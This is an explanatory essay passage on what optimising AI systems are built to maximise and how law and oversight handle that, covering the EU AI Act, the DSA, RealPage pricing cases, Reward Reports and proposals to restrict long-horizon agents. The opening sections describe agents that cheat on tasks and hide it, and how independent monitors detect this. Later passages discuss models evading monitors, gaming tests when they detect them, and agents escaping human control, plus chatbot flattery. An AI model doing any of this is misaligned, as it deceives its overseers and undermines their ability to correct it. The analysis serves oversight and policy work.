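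Rewarding agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible gives them a better option than cheating. Gans and Holden likewise recommend giving agents credit for stopping in cases where they could erase the evidence against them, and OpenAI has begun to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks. The developer must check some reports, or agents will declare difficult tasks impossible. In the example, if the developer checks 20% of reports, falsely reporting a task the agent knows is solvable has an expected reward of 0.64, less than honest work. However, an agent that puts the chance of impossibility between 12.5% and 37.5% would still do best by cheating and concealing it. Reducing the share of reports checked to about 14% would remove that incentive, but a developer who doesn't know how much the monitor misses can't calculate the figure.

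The timing of rewards for honest reports also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating when the reward began at the same time as the penalty. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

Hochberg proposes keeping one monitor out of both training and the selection of model versions, to test whether a model has stopped gaming its objective or is concealing it. Suppose 10% of runs contain concealed cheating, and the training monitor catches 20% of those runs while the independent monitor catches 80%. The monitors would flag 2% and 8% of all runs, and the difference would reveal the concealed cheating. If the cheating had stopped, neither monitor would flag any runs, assuming neither flags honest work. Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement,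 because a model that learns to evade one monitor may also evade another it has never encountered.

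## What does the law require of a stated objective, and who should choose it?

Few laws restrict what an optimising system may maximise. The European Union's AI Act mainly requires companies to write the objective down, and the EU's rules for online platforms require some disclosure to users. American cases about shared pricing software focus on agreements between competitors and the data they pool. The company that builds or buys a system still nearly always chooses its objective, and several researchers want to change that.

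### Objective and intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its objectives. Such a system works with some autonomy and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers both predictive and optimising systems and does not include the OECD's separate category for goal-driven optimisation.

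The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives from implicit ones. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Nobody states an implicit objective, but people can deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. This wording would cover the case Hubinger and colleagues raised, in which a trained network optimises for an objective no programmer wrote.

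The Commission then distinguishes a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. Objectives are internal to the system, while the purpose includes the setting in which people will use it. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, and its success at that also depends on the documents, the instructions and the way staff work.

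A system can fulfil its intended purpose without pursuing its intended goal. The provider of the clinic's software might describe its purpose as "scheduling outpatient appointments", and the software could fulfil that purpose while booking 30 patients for 20 slots. A regulator can use the purpose to identify a wrong objective only if the provider describes it precisely enough to establish that booking 22 patients is better than booking 30.

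The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which optimising systems count as AI?

The Commission excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. It accepts that these systems can infer but considers them "basic data processing". In its view, one possible sign of this is many years of established use.

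One of the Commission's examples is a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate turbulence so that the forecast runs faster. Another is a satellite network that predicts traffic and allocates power and bandwidth, and performs about as well as established methods. The Commission reasons that such systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, not to change how they make decisions "in an intelligent way".

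A system that uses optimisation can still fall under the Act. The same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also lists systems based on search and optimisation among the types of AI that testing bodies may assess. An ambulance service could reasonably conclude that the Act does not cover a learned shortcut for solving its linear programme, but it could be much less sure about the software that chooses the dispatches.

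The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised an earlier version of the guidelines in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission kept the disputed passages in the July 2025 text. ICCL makes three objections:

- The guidelines name linear and logistic regression as examples of excluded methods. ICCL argues that this can apply only where they help to improve optimisation. A logistic regression that helps to decide who qualifies for public benefits should be covered.
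- The Act's own explanatory text says that a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission says that the excluded systems can infer but do not go beyond it.
- The length of time a system has been in use should be irrelevant.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow exclusion from AI rules. Suppose a program takes an hour to find the best ambulance plan, and a learned shortcut finds the same plan in a minute. The objective, constraints and plan are unchanged, and a reviewer can still calculate the plan's score from the formula. Applying AI rules to every such shortcut would cover a lot of ordinary engineering software.

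However, the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The exclusion therefore makes little difference to a weather model, and matters mainly for systems that would otherwise be regulated because of how people use them.

The satellite example shows the danger of using a system's method to decide whether the law covers it. Allocating bandwidth determines which regions get good service, and an objective that counts only total traffic could favour cities over villages. The age of the method does not affect whether that is acceptable. The clinic would overbook whether its software used a decades-old formula or a neural network. A better test would be whether the learned part of a system can change who gets what.

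### What providers have to document

The AI Act requires some companies to state an objective. Providers of *high-risk* systems (those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety components of certain products) must prepare technical documentation. *Annex IV* of the Act requires this to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. *Annex XI* has almost the same wording for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

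Annex IV also requires the provider to explain its main design choices and assumptions, say why its performance metrics are appropriate, identify foreseeable unintended outcomes and describe relevant changes to the system over its life. A conscientious provider of the clinic's software would have to explain why filled slots are a suitable measure and mention that patients might be turned away.

A less conscientious provider could write only that the system "optimises clinic efficiency". The phrase "designed to optimise for" does not clearly require providers to disclose the formula, although the reference to parameters gives a regulator grounds to ask for it. The phrase also covers only what the designers intended, which may differ from what a trained model optimises for.

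The documentation goes to regulators and the bodies that assess systems, not to the public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models supply theirs to the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, on request. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
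| Annex IV documentation for systems in listed areas, such as hiring and ambulance dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex IV documentation for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment firm that installs a candidate-ranking system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without this documentation. If regulators treat new weights in an objective as a significant change, a system may lose the exemption when its weights are adjusted. Such adjustments can be frequent, as they were for Twitter's ranking formula.

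Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that many of the underlying requirements remain in place.

The amendment also narrows the range of products affected. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Suppose a lift's software minimises average waiting time and learns to close the doors quickly, which injures a passenger with a walking frame. The provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the software did what its objective rewarded. A regulator could reply that the timing of lift doors is a safety matter whatever the provider calls it. The regulator has the better argument, but "failure" and "malfunction"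 describe a broken part more naturally than a wrong objective.

### Social media feeds

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ranking social media posts or setting the price of petrol or rented flats, so other laws have to deal with those objectives.

According to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, including feeds, in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

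A plain-language explanation can still omit the numbers that determine the ranking. In the earlier example of two posts, the more provocative one ranks higher only if a reply has more than about 5.3 times the weight of a like. A platform could truthfully write that replies count for more than likes whether they counted 3 times or 27 times as much, and users could not tell from this which post would rank higher.

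Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data about someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would qualify, and so would a list of the posts with the most replies nationwide, even though it still promotes engagement. Article 38 therefore lets users choose a feed that does not profile them, but it does not restrict the objective of any version.

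Other duties concern results. According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users must include their algorithms when they assess and reduce systemic risks, such as disinformation and political polarisation. They must also give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and undergo an independent audit each year. These duties could lead a platform to change its objective, but the platform normally proposes the remedy. Data access may be the most useful of these duties, since Milli and colleagues had to rely on volunteers' browsers to study Twitter's ranking.

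### Shared pricing software in the United States

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows a firm to maximise its own profit. This leaves a gap for programs that learn on their own to keep prices high, as they did in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Authorities have a stronger basis for a case when competitors use the same software, because each firm has dealt with a common supplier and may have given it confidential data.

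The main example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords used it to share private data and align their rents. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data when recommending rents. It could train its models on such data only if it were at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competitors.

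These terms restrict the information and some of the rules that the software uses, but still let it maximise a landlord's revenue. That is a sensible start, since landlords may lawfully seek revenue. However, the terms would not prevent separate programs from learning from public prices to avoid undercutting each other.

A federal court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), but other cases continue. In July 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that private settlements barred five attorneys general from seeking damages on behalf of their residents, but that they could still seek fines and court orders (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Other states argue that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage does not end their claims (Law360, *States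 Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

Some states have passed new laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using these algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing others to adopt the recommended prices. A program that only one firm uses falls outside that definition, even if it learns to punish rivals for cutting prices.

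New York went further on housing and banned landlords from using such software to set rents. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech, and in September 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked part of it. The judge found the company "marginally" likely to win on that claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage is opposing the state's request for reconsideration.

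If courts ultimately decide that a recommended rent is protected speech, states may find it easier to restrict the data used to produce the recommendation, or how landlords use the recommendation, than the recommendation itself. The free-speech argument also looks weaker for software that changes rents without anyone's approval, because changing a rent is an action rather than advice.

### Disclosure, limits and results

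The most direct legal limit on an objective is in Article 5 of the AI Act. It bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The mention of effects matters because a system that maximises time spent on an app could learn to manipulate people even if the company never wrote manipulation into the objective.

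| Rule | Approach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annexes IV and XI | Disclosure to regulators | The choice of objective |
| DSA, Article 27 | Disclosure to users | The exact weights |
| DSA, Article 38 | An alternative feed without profiling | The objective of both feeds |
| DSA, risk assessment and reduction | Results | Which remedy the platform chooses |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | A limit on the objective and on results | Manipulation that does less than significant harm |
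| Federal terms proposed for RealPage | A limit on data and some features | Maximising each landlord's revenue |
| US antitrust law | A ban on agreements between competitors | High prices that programs learn independently |

Disclosure can reveal a wrong objective only if the reader knows what people wanted and can see the details. It does little about an objective that benefits its owner and harms others, since the owner can state it openly. Tenants, for example, would not be surprised if a landlord disclosed that its software maximises rent. Rules about results can catch harms that nobody foresaw, but only after somebody has suffered the harm and somebody has traced it to the system. For pricing software, tracing the harm can mean examining a whole market, as the case of the German petrol stations showed.

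The 2026 amendment offers a possible model for a stronger rule. Its ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers a system whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A similar rule for optimising systems would hold a provider responsible for exploits that reasonable testing would have revealed, whatever purpose the provider had documented. Lawmakers would have to define the harm as clearly as they did for images, which is much harder for something like a bad appointment schedule.

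### Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a document that records what a system optimises and how that changes. They argue that existing documents, such as the "model cards" that describe a trained model, are too static. A system that learns from its users can change after release, and so can the behaviour of the people around it.

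A Reward Report has six sections. The clinic's might contain the following:

| Section | What it covers | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when | The outpatient managers, since March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways to game it | Rewards filled slots; staff also count patients turned away |
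| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can object | Patients and receptionists; patients can complain to the manager |
| Implementation | How designers built and measured the reward | Check-ins at the desk count as filled slots |
| Evaluation | How designers tested the system, and how far the tests apply to real use | A simulation based on last year's records |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and what has changed | Every three months, or if staff turn away more than two patients in a day |

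The second section is particularly useful because it separates the measures in the reward from those people use for oversight, and the designers have to explain why the oversight measures are not in the reward. The last section includes a *changelog*, which records each update and the reason for it. If the clinic raised its limit from 22 bookings to 30, the changelog would show who decided that and what they expected to happen.

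Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. They drew on Meta's published documents and corresponded with the chatbot's designers. They raise questions that a description of the model alone would leave out, such as whether conversation length counts as success, how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the company take it offline and who could veto its use. The first question matters because an engagement measure like conversation length could reward a chatbot for keeping lonely people talking.

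A changelog could also have helped with the GPT-4o update. When OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, an entry would have prompted someone to ask which oversight measure would detect flattery, and to notice that the release checks included none. But people can ignore what a report reveals, and OpenAI had already overruled its testers' doubts.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act already requires some of the information in Reward Reports, including the objective, the suitability of the metrics and changes over time. Reward Reports also cover who is affected, how they can object and which events should trigger a review. Regulators could ask for these additions without creating a new kind of document. However, publishing the exact weights in an objective can help spammers game a feed and competitors copy it. A company could publish the goals, oversight measures and changelog, and give the weights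 only to auditors.

### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a much stricter rule for a small class of systems. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. They would forbid developers from building such agents that are capable enough to be dangerous, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

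They argue that a very capable agent that maximises reward over a long period could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies it and preventing people from interfering. Testing may not show whether a particular agent would do this, because an agent capable of escaping control might recognise the test and behave well, and a test that offered a real chance to escape would be dangerous. Evidence that current models cheat less when a prompt mentions a test makes this concern more credible, although those models were gaming ordinary tasks, not trying to escape human control.

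One proposal would limit how far into the future a system's objective reaches. In a simple reinforcement-learning system, a regulator could start by capping the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward 44 steps ahead counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.999, a reward has to be about 4,600 steps ahead to count for that little. A step could last a second or a day, so the rule would have to set the limit in units of time rather than steps.

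The time horizon is harder to determine for a language-model agent. Its reward may come at the end of a task, and developers can make the tasks longer. The agent might also learn a goal that extends beyond its training tasks. Limiting the training horizon would then reduce the agent's incentive to plan further ahead but would not guarantee that it doesn't.

The threshold for "capable enough to be dangerous" is the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, and a limit based on computing power would become less reliable as training methods improved. Many customers want the systems that a ban would remove, so companies and governments have a reason to set the threshold too high. But if tests of such agents are either unsafe or uninformative, waiting for clear evidence of danger would be a poor policy.

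The ban would not apply to ordinary systems. A pricing program that plans two days ahead can already learn to keep prices high, but its capabilities are far too limited for the ban to cover it.

### Democratic control of objectives

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks the central problem is who chooses the objective. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he argues that AI usually harms people by successfully maximising something that benefits its owners. For example, a feed that promotes outrage may be good for advertising profits, and a hiring system that screens out people likely to have caring responsibilities may be good for an employer.

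He sets out the economics in Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*. Let dVᵢ be the gain or loss that a small change causes for person i, and let ωᵢ be the weight society gives to that person's welfare. The change in social welfare is then

dF = Σ ωᵢ × dVᵢ

The petrol stations described earlier show why the weights matter. When the price rises from €1.55 to €1.65, each station's daily profit rises by €85. Its customers pay €90 more for the 900 litres they still buy. They also buy 100 fewer litres, which adds about €5 to their loss if demand falls steadily as the price rises, so they lose about €95 in all.

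If a euro counts equally for everyone, social welfare falls by €10 a day. If a euro counts twice as much for drivers as for the owner, it falls by €105. The pricing software gives drivers a weight of zero, so it records a gain of €85. The fault is in the weights, so more accurate software would not correct it.

Kasy doubts that companies will choose better weights voluntarily, since managers have to make a profit whatever their personal ethics. He also thinks rules that prevent only the worst harms are inadequate. Giving individuals property rights over their data would not be enough either, because a model can use one person's data to make predictions about another. He concludes that the people affected by a system should share control over its objective and over the data and computing power needed to build it. They could do this in workplaces, nationally or globally. Unions, consumer groups,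 journalists, courts and legislators could pressure companies to accept shared control.

This argument applies well to pricing software, but less well to objectives that produce results their owners did not want. OpenAI did not want a chatbot that flattered people into bad decisions, and the clinic's managers did not want to send patients home. The clinic would still have overbooked if the patients had voted for filled slots as the objective. Democratic control can change whose interests count, but people would still need to find measures that reflect those interests and are hard to game.

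Kasy acknowledges that his book offers no detailed blueprint. He discusses options such as *sortition*, which means choosing decision-makers by lot, and *liquid democracy*, in which people can vote directly or delegate their vote. Both would take time, and few people would want to vote on the discount factor of a scheduling program, though they might well want a say in its consequences. In the ambulance example, a rule that nobody waits more than 12 minutes adds nine minutes to the total driving time. A panel of residents could decide whether the rule is worth the extra driving, and engineers could then write it into the program as a constraint.

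Work by John and colleagues on proxy failure suggests that a public body may also face no outside pressure to correct a bad objective. A democratically chosen objective would therefore need a review date and an independent measure of whether it was working.

### Does a written objective make value choices easier to challenge?

The economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller see an advantage in having to state an objective. In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), they argue that because people who use machine learning have to specify what it should optimise, explaining such a system forces policymakers to be more explicit about their values and political choices, and exposes previously hidden trade-offs.

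Suppose a dispatcher has always sent the nearest ambulances to the town and left the village to wait. The dispatcher may never have stated a rule, and villagers who complained would hear that every emergency is different. Once the service writes a linear programme, anyone who can read it can see that it minimises total driving time and that the village waits 15 minutes when it could wait 12. The service may have treated the village no better before, but villagers now have a specific choice to challenge.

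This is a strong argument against solving the problem by returning every decision to human discretion. It also suggests that a bad objective can be useful if people see it early enough. The clinic's managers might have noticed their mistake as soon as they had to write down how many filled slots would make up for one patient sent home.

The benefit of stating an objective depends on who can read it. Under the AI Act, the documentation goes to regulators, so villagers might never see it. Even if the formula is published, readers can miss choices made in settings that look technical, such as a discount factor or an eight-minute target.

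Some goals also keep political support because they are vague. Council members may agree that an ambulance service should be "fast and fair" but disagree about how many extra minutes of waiting to accept for fairness. Putting a number on that tradeoff could start an honest debate, or it could lead officials to choose whichever number is easiest to defend and present it as the engineers' decision.

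Coyle and Weller add that technical explanations will often work only if the organisations using these systems are trustworthy and accountable. For example, an ambulance service might publish its objective but give the village no way to challenge or change it.
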